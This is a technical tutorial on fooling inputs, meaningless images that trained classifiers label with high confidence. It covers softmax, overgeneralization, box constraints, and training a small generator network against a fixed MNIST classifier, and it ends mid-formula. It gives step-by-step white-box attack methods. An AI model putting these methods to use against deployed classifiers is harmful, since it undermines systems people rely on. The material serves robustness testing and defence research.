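# Generator Networks That Produce Fooling Inputs for Trained Classifiers

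## Confident predictions on meaningless inputs

A fooling input is one that people cannot recognize but that a trained classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes) assigns to a class with high confidence. For example, a classifier may label an image that looks like television static or a few grey smears as a handwritten 3 with 99% confidence. One way to produce such inputs is with a fooling generator network, a small neural network whose output goes into the classifier. An attacker adjusts the generator's parameters until the classifier assigns its output to a chosen class. Kardan and Stanley (2016) introduced this method in *Fitted Learning* as a simple way to measure how easily a trained network is fooled. Spigler (2017) used it in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* to compare defenses, including COOL, a redesigned output layer that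 Kardan and Stanley had also proposed in *Fitted Learning*.

The weakness also appears in later networks. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reports high-confidence fooling inputs for three well-known photograph classifiers, of which the newest design was the easiest to fool.

### From pixels to a confidence

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing them by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, so the image becomes a vector $x$ in $[0,1]^{784}$, a point in a cube with 784 dimensions. Every point in that cube is a valid image, but as Spigler notes, a point drawn at random has a negligible chance of being a recognizable picture.

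MNIST, the standard small benchmark in this format, holds 70,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) keeps the size, format and split but replaces the digits with ten kinds of clothing and accessories from the retailer Zalando. It is meant as a harder drop-in substitute.

A neural-network classifier turns $x$ into one number per class. These numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into shares:

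$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The $k$ shares are positive and add up to 1 for every input $x$, so the formula has no output for "none of these". The classifier outputs the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. Confidence has the form of a probability, but the formula doesn't make it match how often the classifier is right.

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the classifier reports the first class with 66.5% confidence. Only the gaps between logits matter (adding 100 to all three changes nothing), and confidence rises quickly as the gaps widen. With logits of 10, 5 and 0, it is 99.3%.

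Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy. For a single input whose desired class is $t$, it is

$$L = -\ln p_t .$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the desired class is 1 and 2.41 if it is 3. Researchers usually count a fooling input as a success only if the classifier's confidence is above a fooling threshold of 90% or 99%, which correspond to losses of about 0.105 and 0.010, respectively.

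Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes how the loss would change with each parameter of the network and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass by applying the chain rule from the loss backwards through the layers. The pass starts with the derivative of $L$ with respect to each logit $z_i$, which for softmax and cross-entropy is simply $p_i - 1$ for the desired class and $p_i$ for every other class. If class 3 is the desired class in the example above, the three derivatives are 0.665, 0.245 and −0.910. A step therefore raises the third logit and lowers the other two, the first more than the second.

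Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels as well as the parameters. The pixel gradients show how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Ordinary training does not use them, but an attacker can. The attacker keeps the parameters of the trained classifier (the target network) fixed, picks a class for it to report (the target class), and uses the pixel gradients to change the input.

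### What counts as a fooling input

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, who bred such pictures with evolutionary algorithms, named them "fooling images" and set them against a discovery made shortly before. A change to a photograph of a lion, too small for a person to notice, can make a network report a library. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to the original while changing the model's prediction. A person looking at the altered lion sees a lion and is right. A fooling input has no original, and there is no right answer for the classifier to miss. (Usage varies, and some psychologists file both kinds under "adversarial images".)

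A natural image of an unknown class differs from a fooling input. Spigler shows a linear classifier, trained only on the digits 0 and 6, that assigns a handwritten 9 to the class "6". This involves no attack, and any person can read the 9. Spigler also shows a fooling input, a patch of noise that the same classifier labels "0".

*Fooling Examples* (Zhang, Chen and Qian, 2023) formally distinguishes fooling examples from adversarial examples. In an adversarial example, people give the correct label, which is one the classifier knows, but the classifier outputs a different one. In a fooling example, both the person's answer and the true answer are "unrecognizable", but the classifier still outputs a class. This definition should also require high confidence, because a softmax classifier outputs some class for every input, so all static would otherwise qualify. Kardan and Stanley do require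 high confidence, but instead of using a human judge, they require that the input not come from the distribution behind the training data. Spigler's 9 would qualify under their definition. The definition that fits the experiments requires both high confidence from the classifier and an input that people find unrecognizable.

"Unrecognizable" is still a matter of degree, as crude sketches show. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) collected sketches made under time limits and asked other people to label them from a list of 1,854 names. People chose the right name for about 3% of four-second sketches and 20% of 32-second ones. By that count most of the sketches are unrecognizable, but the wrong labels tended to be related in meaning to the right one, so viewers had clearly recognized something. Suppose a network labels a four-second sketch of a lion "lion" with 99% confidence. The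 sketch fits neither of the definitions by Zhang and colleagues, because both assume that the person's answer and the true answer agree. It seems wrong to call it a fooling input, since the network has correctly identified what the artist drew. If the network instead labels it "banjo", it has made an ordinary mistake about a poor drawing.

Published fooling images raise the same difficulty. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the images from Nguyen and colleagues, each with the network's label and a random one. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, which seems to challenge the description of the images as unrecognizable. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data, ran new experiments and found a much smaller effect. With all 48 labels on offer, agreement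 was about 10%, against 2% for pure guessing. A few images accounted for much of that agreement, including the "chain-link fence" image, which does depict a chain-link fence. When the wrong labels also matched the image's obvious colors or shapes, agreement on ten of the images fell to 28.5%, against 25% for guessing. People did no better than chance on noise-like images made to fool an MNIST network.

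Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. A reasonable test, then, is whether viewers would name the object without being given a list of labels. By that test, the MNIST noise is a fooling input and the fence is not. The sketch is still a borderline case, and probably has to be. A program that checks only the classifier's confidence cannot apply this test, so a person has to look at the images.

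### Overgeneralization

Kardan and Stanley explain the phenomenon with a classifier that tells apples from watermelons by weight. Its training set holds two apples, of 0.2 and 0.25 kg, and two watermelons, of 5.25 and 7.3 kg. A method that keeps the boundary as far as possible from both classes puts it midway between the heaviest apple and the lightest watermelon, at 2.75 kg. The classifier then labels anything heavier a watermelon, including a 50 kg object, even though there may be no fruit that heavy.

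The classifier's confidence makes the problem worse. Suppose it computes the probability of "watermelon" as $1/(1+e^{-(w-2.75)})$, where $w$ is the weight in kilograms. This is softmax for two classes, with a steepness chosen for illustration.

| Weight | Reported class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg (empty scale) | apple | 94.0% |
| 0.25 kg (training example) | apple | 92.4% |
| 2.5 kg | apple | 56.2% |
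| 5.25 kg (training example) | watermelon | 92.4% |
| 7.3 kg (training example) | watermelon | 99.0% |
| 50 kg | watermelon | above 99.9999% |

The classifier's confidence is sensibly low near 2.75 kg, but it is highest at a weight far from any training example. The classifier is also more confident that an empty scale holds an apple than it is about either real apple. Overgeneralization means assigning confident labels to regions far from the training data, and Kardan and Stanley regard fooling as its direct consequence. Rejecting low-confidence answers would not help, since the 50 kg object passes any threshold that a real watermelon passes.

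A wider margin would not solve the problem. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, 2.5 kg here, and it depends only on the two examples that face each other across the gap. Replacing the 7.3 kg watermelon with a 20 kg one would not move the boundary. The margin therefore separates watermelons from apples but sets no limit on how heavy a watermelon may be. For the same reason, according to Kardan and Stanley, combining several classifiers in an ensemble does not solve the problem on its own. "Fooling is not a problem of the margin," they write, and an ensemble only produces a better boundary with a larger margin.

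Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, make the same point about support vector machines. Once a plane separates bicycles from airplanes, the classifier labels everything on the airplane side an airplane, with confidence that grows with distance from the plane. One method they describe, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second, parallel plane to bound the class on its far side. This would be enough for fruit measured only by weight, but in a space of 784 dimensions, the slab between the two planes is bounded in only one direction and extends forever in the other 783.

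Neural networks draw curved boundaries between classes, but they still don't limit how far a class extends away from the boundary. Kardan and Stanley trained conventional networks on points that lay only on two concentric circles, one circle per class. The networks assigned the whole plane outside the circles to the outer class and the disc in the middle to the inner class, even though the disc contained no training points. A network with three hidden layers found a better boundary between the circles than one with a single hidden layer, but it also tended to keep its outputs high far from the data.

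*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a theorem that explains these confident predictions in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, and a straight line leading away from the data eventually stays inside a single linear piece. From there, the gaps between the logits almost always grow in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns the growing gaps into a confidence that approaches 100%.

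Pixel values are bounded, however, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a fooling input for every class inside the cube of legal images. Whether one exists for a given network has to be tested by experiment. The search space is large, since opposite corners of the cube are $\sqrt{784} = 28$ units apart even though no pixel changes by more than 1.

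### What the attacker can use

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Gupta and colleagues further divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the softmax scores or only the top label. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also requires knowledge of the training data, so an attacker who knows the network but not the data counts as "gray-box". Work on fooling inputs generally uses the looser definition, under which the generator method is a white-box attack, since it needs the network's gradients but does not use the training data.

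One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to all 784 pixels. An attacker who sees only the scores could estimate the same slopes by slightly changing one pixel at a time, but would need 784 extra queries for each step. Full access is a strong assumption about a real intruder, but the main reason to study it, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. A researcher checking a defense also has access to the network already.

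With the target network's parameters fixed, the attacker must find an $x$ that makes $-\ln p_t(x)$ small while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Plain gradient descent on the pixels can reduce this loss, but it doesn't enforce the bounds, so a step can leave a pixel at 1.3 or −0.2.

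## Keeping every pixel in range with a sigmoid output

The requirement that $0 \le x_i \le 1$ for every pixel $i$ is called a box constraint. The fooling generator network satisfies it by ending in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Other attacks let pixel values leave this range and then correct them, or use an optimization algorithm that enforces the bounds.

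### Bounds, projection, clipping and substitution

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, left the bounds to the algorithm. To turn an image $x$ with $m$ pixels into an adversarial example of class $l$, they looked for a small change $r$ by solving

$$\text{minimize } \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to } \; x+r \in [0,1]^m ,$$

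where $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change counts. Their solver was L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and accepts an upper and lower bound for each variable. A fooling attack has no original image, so the term $c\,|r|$ drops out and only the loss and the bounds remain. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the solver found adversarial examples reliably, but constrained optimization of this kind was too expensive to run inside a training loop.

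Projected gradient descent is simpler. It takes an ordinary step of size $\eta$ and then cuts every pixel back to the legal range:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(x - \eta\, \nabla_x L(x)\big), \qquad \text{clip}(v) = \min(\max(v, 0),\, 1).$$

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) warn that clipping pixels back into range after each step can work poorly with optimizers that carry information from one step to the next. Momentum, for example, adds part of each step to the following one. If a step takes a pixel from 0.95 to 1.3 and the clip returns it to 1, the stored momentum still pushes the pixel above 1.

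Clipped gradient descent applies the clip inside the loss. The attacker minimizes $L(\text{clip}(v))$ over a variable $v$ that can take any value, so the network only receives legal pixels. But if some $v_i$ reaches 1.3, moving it to 1.29 leaves the pixel at 1 and the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to $v_i$ is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the pixel white even if grey would give a lower loss.

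A change of variables removes that flat region. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as

$$x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$$

and search over $w_i$, which can be any real number. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1. The formula is a sigmoid in disguise:

$$\frac{\tanh w + 1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^{w}-e^{-w}}{e^{w}+e^{-w}} + 1\right) = \frac{e^{w}}{e^{w}+e^{-w}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2w}} = \sigma(2w),$$

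where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid. With $w = 1$, both sides give 0.881. The two forms reach exactly the same images and differ only in step size. In plain gradient descent, a learning rate of $\eta$ on $w$ moves a pixel as far as a rate of $4\eta$ on $a = 2w$: one factor of 2 comes from the gradient and the other from converting $w$ back into $a$.

In the generator, $a$ is the pre-activation of an output unit, and training changes it by changing the generator's weights. Kardan and Stanley say that one advantage of the method over earlier searches is that it does not use constrained optimization.

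### How the methods compare

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner tested projected descent, clipped descent and the change of variables, each with seven loss functions, on 1,000 random cases. For each case they tried 20 values of $c$ and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable. The table gives the mean Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with the success rate in brackets, for some of their MNIST results with randomly chosen target classes.

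| Loss function | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Difference between softmax shares | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |

With the two losses that always worked, the change of variables and projection needed perturbations of nearly the same size, while clipped descent needed perturbations almost a fifth larger than the change of variables did. Success rates matter more than perturbation size for a fooling attack, and all three methods always succeeded with cross-entropy, the loss that Kardan and Stanley use to train the generator.

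The change of variables failed most often in the bottom row, which uses the top row's formula with softmax outputs instead of logits. The mean distance in this row is low, but it includes only the 44% of attacks that worked, so it doesn't show that the images are better.

Projection has stayed in use since. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) reports that the main attacks of the time kept pixels in range by clipping. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses a simple projection, as does *SPIN* (2026), which slightly alters photographs to protect them from editing by image generators.

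The quality of the projection can matter when an attack has a second constraint besides pixel range. *Mind the box* (2021) covers attacks that must also limit the sum of all the changes. Projecting exactly onto both constraints beat an approximate projection in almost all cases. Fooling attacks only need to keep pixels in range, and clipping each pixel already gives the nearest legal image, so they don't need a better projection.

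Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, chose tanh over clipping, citing the flat spots. They used a step size of 1.0 on the tanh variable, against 0.007 on the pixels for the attacks they compared it with, and smaller steps worked worse. Their attack outperformed the others, but it also mixes image regions and adapts its step sizes, so the results don't show how much tanh contributed. The 2016 table is more direct evidence, but it covers small networks and adversarial examples rather than fooling inputs.

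A change of variables could also harm the search by creating local minima that the original problem doesn't have, where gradient descent gets stuck. *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* (2022) shows that some substitutions do this, but that open maps, which send every neighborhood of a point onto a neighborhood of its image, never do. The sigmoid is continuous and strictly increasing, so it is open and adds no false minima. However, if the best value for a pixel is exactly 1, the matching pre-activation is infinite, so the search can approach that value but never reach it.

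### Saturation near black and white

The derivative of the sigmoid has a convenient form:

$$\frac{dx}{da} = \sigma(a)\,(1-\sigma(a)) = x(1-x).$$

It is largest for a mid-grey pixel and shrinks toward zero at both ends. For an attacker who adjusts $a$ directly by plain gradient descent, the factor counts twice. The chain rule multiplies the pixel's gradient by $x(1-x)$ to get the gradient for $a$, and the resulting step in $a$ shrinks by the same factor when it becomes a change in the pixel:

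$$\Delta x \approx -\eta\,\big[x(1-x)\big]^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

| Pre-activation $a$ | Pixel $x$ | $x(1-x)$ | Slowdown relative to mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 8 times |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 640 times |
| 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | about 63,000 times |

The figures for black are the same, at pixel values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A pixel that has mistakenly become almost white therefore takes a very long time to recover. Adam reduces the slowdown because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels one of the two factors. At 0.99, the slowdown is then about 25 times instead of 640.

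How much this hinders the search depends on where it starts. An MNIST digit is mostly pure black background, so Carlini and Wagner's attacks began with most pixels at the flat end of the curve. That may partly explain the 44% in their table, since a loss built on softmax probabilities already has small gradients when the network assigns the original digit a probability near 1.

Glorot initialization, which scales random starting weights to the size of the layer, can keep a generator's sigmoid outputs away from saturation at the start of training. Kardan and Stanley used it in their MNIST experiments. If they also used it for their generator, which turns 784 random numbers between 0 and 1 into 784 pixels, the pre-activations would start with a standard deviation of about 0.58. About 95% of the pixels would then begin between 0.24 and 0.76, where the sigmoid is still steep. Saturation would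 become a problem only if the attack needed nearly black or white pixels.

### Rounding and rescaling

In exact arithmetic the sigmoid never outputs 0 or 1. The saved image can still contain pure black and pure white pixels, because each output $x$ is stored as the nearest whole number to $255x$. Any pre-activation below −6.23 is rounded to black, and any above 6.23 to white. In 32-bit arithmetic, a pre-activation above roughly 17 gives exactly 1 before saving. The sigmoid's derivative is then exactly zero, so the gradient through that pixel cannot change it.

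Rounding shifts a pixel by at most 1/510, or about 0.002. This is small, but it can push an input back below 99% confidence if the trial stopped as soon as it passed that threshold. Suppose the logit gap between the target class and the rest changes by 0.05 for each unit of change in a pixel. If all 784 rounding errors were this large and reduced the gap, it would shrink by 0.077, and a confidence of 99.00% would fall to 98.92%. Carlini and Wagner took the effect seriously because some of their attacks changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They repaired any damage by altering one pixel at a time, which never failed. A fooling attack can fix the problem more easily by running for a few more updates and checking the confidence of the rounded image.

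A rescaling error can do more damage. For MNIST, Kardan and Stanley only divided the pixels by 255, so a sigmoid output matches what the target network expects. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, they subtracted the mean at each pixel location and divided by the standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 (round numbers for illustration), the legal range becomes −2 to 2. A sigmoid wired straight into such a network covers only the part from 0 to 1, which corresponds to original values between 0.5 and 0.75. The attack would search a quarter of the range for each color value, and its failure would be weak evidence that the network resists fooling. The cure is to apply the same standardization to the generator's output:

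$$u_i = \frac{\sigma(a_i) - \mu_i}{s_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation from the training data. Backpropagation passes through this step without difficulty and multiplies the gradient by $1/s_i$.

### What the range guarantees

The sigmoid keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the output can be saved and displayed as an image, but it guarantees nothing else about the output. Attacks that make adversarial examples also limit how far each pixel may move from its value in a real photograph (0.07 in Liu and Lyu's experiments), which keeps the result recognizable. The generator has no such limit, so its output need not resemble any real image. It may also produce a legible 3, because images with pixels between 0 and 1 include every handwritten digit.

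### Why a bounded range does not prevent fooling

The theorem of Hein and colleagues suggests an easy way to get high confidence, which is to multiply an image by a large enough number. On each linear piece $Q_l$ of a ReLU network, the logits are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$. The theorem assumes that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a scaling factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ with

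$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon .$$

The proof uses the fact that the pieces are convex and finite in number. The ray from the origin through $x$ therefore cannot re-enter a piece it has left, so it eventually stays in one piece. There, each logit at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of the matrix for class $k$, and the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ has the largest logit once $\alpha$ is large enough. If there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.2 per unit of $\alpha$, confidence is 88% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$, ignoring the constants $a_k$.

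Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs shrink with distance from the training points, give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

Capping pixels at 1 severely limits this route, because an image whose brightest pixel is $m$ can be scaled by at most $1/m$. In uniform noise with 784 pixels, the brightest is typically about 0.999, so the image can be scaled by only about 1.001. Even without the cap, an attacker could not rely on the theorem to reach a particular target class, because the network determines the class $k$.

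Meaningless images can still get high confidence when every pixel is in range. Hein and colleagues scaled uniform noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the scaled images back into the legal range, the MNIST network still gave confidence above 95% on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network did so on 99.9%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the color values to the maximum, so the images are nearly white with scattered dark specks. The experiment counted high confidence in any class, which is easier to get than high confidence in a chosen one.

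A generator can also fool a network that doesn't use ReLUs. Kardan and Stanley's MNIST networks had sigmoid hidden units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, so the logits were bounded for every input. The generator still fooled their conventional network in every trial.

The number of pixels is a better explanation. If the logit gap has a slope of $0.05$ or $-0.05$ with respect to each of 784 pixels, moving every pixel by 0.3 in the favorable direction widens the gap by $784 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 \approx 11.8$. Starting from a tie among ten classes, this gives 99.99% confidence, and the pixels of a mid-grey image stay in range after the change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to small effects like these adding up across many pixels, and Kardan and Stanley note that its appendix extends the explanation to inputs that resemble no training image.

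Training can remove much of the region of the cube where a classifier is confident. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the point of highest confidence, and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly there. Afterward, none of the scaled and clipped noise images got more than 95% confidence from the MNIST network, but 50.2% of them still did from a network trained on photographs of house numbers. The theorem still applies to the retrained MNIST network, but the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$.

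## Training the generator toward a chosen class

The fooling generator network $g$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $x = g(z)$ that the target network $f$ should assign to the target class $t$. The attack keeps $z$ fixed and changes only the generator's parameters, whereas earlier methods searched for the image directly.

### One trial, step by step

A trial is one attempt to reach one target class from one random start. In Kardan and Stanley's MNIST experiment, it runs as follows:

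1. Draw 784 numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 as $z$, and give the generator random starting weights.
2. Compute the image $x = g(z)$.
3. Feed $x$ to the target network. If its confidence in the target class, $p_t$, is above 99%, stop and count a success.
4. Otherwise, compute the cross-entropy loss $L = -\ln p_t$.
5. Backpropagate the loss through the target network to the pixels, and from the pixels to the generator's parameters.
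6. Take one gradient step on the generator's parameters only, then go back to step 2.

The update budget is the maximum number of parameter updates allowed before a trial counts as a failure, here 10,000. Spigler reused this procedure from *Mitigating Fooling With Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer Neural Networks* (2017), the conference version of Kardan and Stanley's work.

Keeping the target network fixed means leaving its parameters out of step 6. Step 5 still needs the network, because the gradient can only reach $g$ through $f$. If the target network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, the attacker should disable dropout. Otherwise, each update trains $g$ against a slightly different classifier.

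Kardan and Stanley describe the method as a generative adversarial approach. The phrase comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to imitate real data while a second network learns to distinguish the generator's output from that data. The resemblance is loose, since the classifier stays fixed while the fooling generator trains, and the training uses no real images. The generator also receives only one $z$, so a successful trial produces a single image.

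### The objective

Kardan and Stanley state the attacker's problem as

$$\text{minimize } \; \|f(g(z)) - h^{-1}(l)\|_2 ,$$

where $l$ is the target class, $h$ converts the network's outputs into a label, and $h^{-1}(l)$ is the ideal output for that label. For the digit 3, the ideal output is a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the position for 3 and zeros everywhere else, known as a one-hot vector. (They call $h$ invertible, but many different outputs lead to the same label, so the formula only works if $h^{-1}(l)$ simply means the one-hot vector.)

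In their experiments they replaced this distance with cross-entropy. Both are smallest when the target class's probability, $p_t$, is 100%, but their gradients differ greatly when $p_t$ is small. With two classes, the distance equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_t)$. As the gap between the two logits changes, the distance changes at a rate of $\sqrt{2}\,p_t(1-p_t)$ and cross-entropy at a rate of $1-p_t$. When $p_t$ is only 0.1%, those rates are 0.0014 and 0.999. The distance is therefore almost flat when $p_t$ is small, and plain gradient descent on it would make little progress.

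Kardan and Stanley's own defense, COOL, needs a different loss because it gives each class several output units, ten in this experiment. All 100 units share one softmax, and in training each unit of the correct class has a target of 1/10. The score for a class is the product of its ten outputs, which can be multiplied by $10^{10}$ so that perfect agreement gives 1. Kardan and Stanley trained the generator on the errors of the ten separate units instead of on the product. This sounds like a weaker attack, since the fooling threshold applies to the product. But if the units keep their training targets, the loss is

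$$L = -\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ln p_i = \ln 10 - \tfrac{1}{10} \ln S, \qquad S = 10^{10}\, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{10},$$

so lowering the loss always raises the score $S$. Training on $-\ln S$ directly would push every pixel in the same direction, with a gradient ten times as large.

Spigler's defense multiplies the classifier's outputs by an autoencoder score. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and the score is high when it reproduces the input accurately. In the main experiments, Spigler computed the generator's loss from the outputs before this multiplication. The gradient therefore contains no information about the autoencoder score, so a trial can drive its loss close to zero and still fail.

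### What a single layer does

The generator in the MNIST experiments is as small as a network can be. It has one fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs, followed by a sigmoid, and both papers give a learning rate of 0.00001. The layer computes the pre-activations $u$ and then the pixels $x$:

$$u = Wz + b, \qquad x = \sigma(u).$$

The matrix $W$ has 614,656 weights and $b$ has 784 biases, a total of 615,440 trainable parameters for an image of 784 pixels. Neither Kardan and Stanley nor Spigler works out what these parameters contribute, but a short calculation shows that it is very little.

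Let $\delta = \partial L/\partial u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activations. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight from input $j$ to pixel $i$ is $\delta_i z_j$, and the gradient for the bias of pixel $i$ is $\delta_i$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W' = W - \eta\,\delta z^{\mathsf T}, \qquad b' = b - \eta\,\delta .$$

Feeding the same $z$ through the updated layer gives

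$$u' = W'z + b' = u - \eta\,\delta\,(z^{\mathsf T} z) - \eta\,\delta = u - \eta\,(\|z\|^2 + 1)\,\delta .$$

An attacker could discard the generator and get the same images by running gradient descent directly on the 784 pre-activations, with a learning rate of $\eta(\|z\|^2+1)$. The first step would produce the same image as training the generator, so the next gradient would also be the same, and so on for every later step. This equivalence is exact apart from rounding error, but it requires a single-layer generator and a fixed $z$. It also holds with momentum, because momentum only adds up past gradients, which all contain the same $z$.

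Training the one-layer generator amounts to gradient descent on the pre-activations with a larger step. Each row of its weights can change only by multiples of $z^{\mathsf T}$, which leaves one useful degree of freedom per pixel. The random input helps set the starting image and fixes the step size.

By the same formula, if the attacker feeds a new random $z'$ to a trained generator, the accumulated shift in each pre-activation is $(z^{\mathsf T} z' + 1)/(\|z\|^2+1)$ times the original shift. For MNIST-sized inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this factor is about 197/262, or three quarters, so most of what training added is a fixed pattern that appears in the output for any such input.

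### Two pixels by hand

Suppose images have only two pixels, and a classifier sorts them into "left" (the left pixel is bright) and "right" (the right pixel is bright). Its logits are $6x_1$ for left and $4x_2$ for right, so its confidence in left is $\sigma(6x_1 - 4x_2)$. The attacker wants "left" and uses a learning rate of 0.5, with $z = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, biases of zero, and starting weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

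The sigmoid turns the pre-activations, −1 and 1, into pixel values of 0.269 and 0.731. The logit gap is $6 \times 0.269 - 4 \times 0.731 = -1.31$, so the classifier assigns "left" a probability of 21.2% and predicts "right".

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $p_t - 1 = -0.7876$. To get $\delta$, multiply it by each pixel's coefficient in the gap and by the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.1966 for both pixels:

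$$\delta_1 = -0.7876 \times 6 \times 0.1966 = -0.9291, \qquad \delta_2 = -0.7876 \times (-4) \times 0.1966 = 0.6194 .$$

The first row of $W$ changes by $-0.5 \times (-0.9291) \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and becomes $(-0.7213,\ -0.1284)$, and its bias rises to 0.4646. The new first pre-activation is

$$0.6 \times (-0.7213) + 0.8 \times (-0.1284) + 0.4646 = -0.0709 .$$

The shortcut gives the same number without updating the weights. Since $\|z\|^2 = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, the effective learning rate is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the result is $-1 - 1 \times (-0.9291) = -0.0709$. Repeating the step gives the following values.

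| Updates | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Left pixel | Right pixel | Loss | Confidence in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1.549 | 21.2% |
| 1 | −0.071 | 0.381 | 0.482 | 0.594 | 0.467 | 62.7% |
| 2 | 0.489 | 0.020 | 0.620 | 0.505 | 0.168 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 0.707 | −0.134 | 0.670 | 0.466 | 0.110 | 89.6% |
| 4 | 0.845 | −0.238 | 0.700 | 0.441 | 0.084 | 91.9% |

After four updates, the trial has passed a 90% threshold with an image of two shades of grey, quite unlike a bright pixel next to a dark one. Reaching 99% would take roughly 80 updates. The gradient contains the factor $1 - p_t$, so the steps shrink as confidence rises, and they shrink further as the sigmoid flattens.

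### The size of a step on MNIST

The square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. With 784 such numbers, $\|z\|^2$ is about 261 and varies by only about 3% between draws. The learning rate of 0.00001 therefore acts on the pre-activations like a rate of $0.00001 \times 262 \approx 0.0026$.

This multiplier depends on the image size and on how the attacker draws $z$. A 32 by 32 pixel color image has 3,072 values, so with uniform inputs the same learning rate would act like 0.010. For MNIST, drawing $z$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 instead would triple the effective rate. Two attacks with the same published learning rate may therefore take steps of quite different sizes.

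The calculation so far assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the steps are much larger. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of its square, and updates the parameter by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

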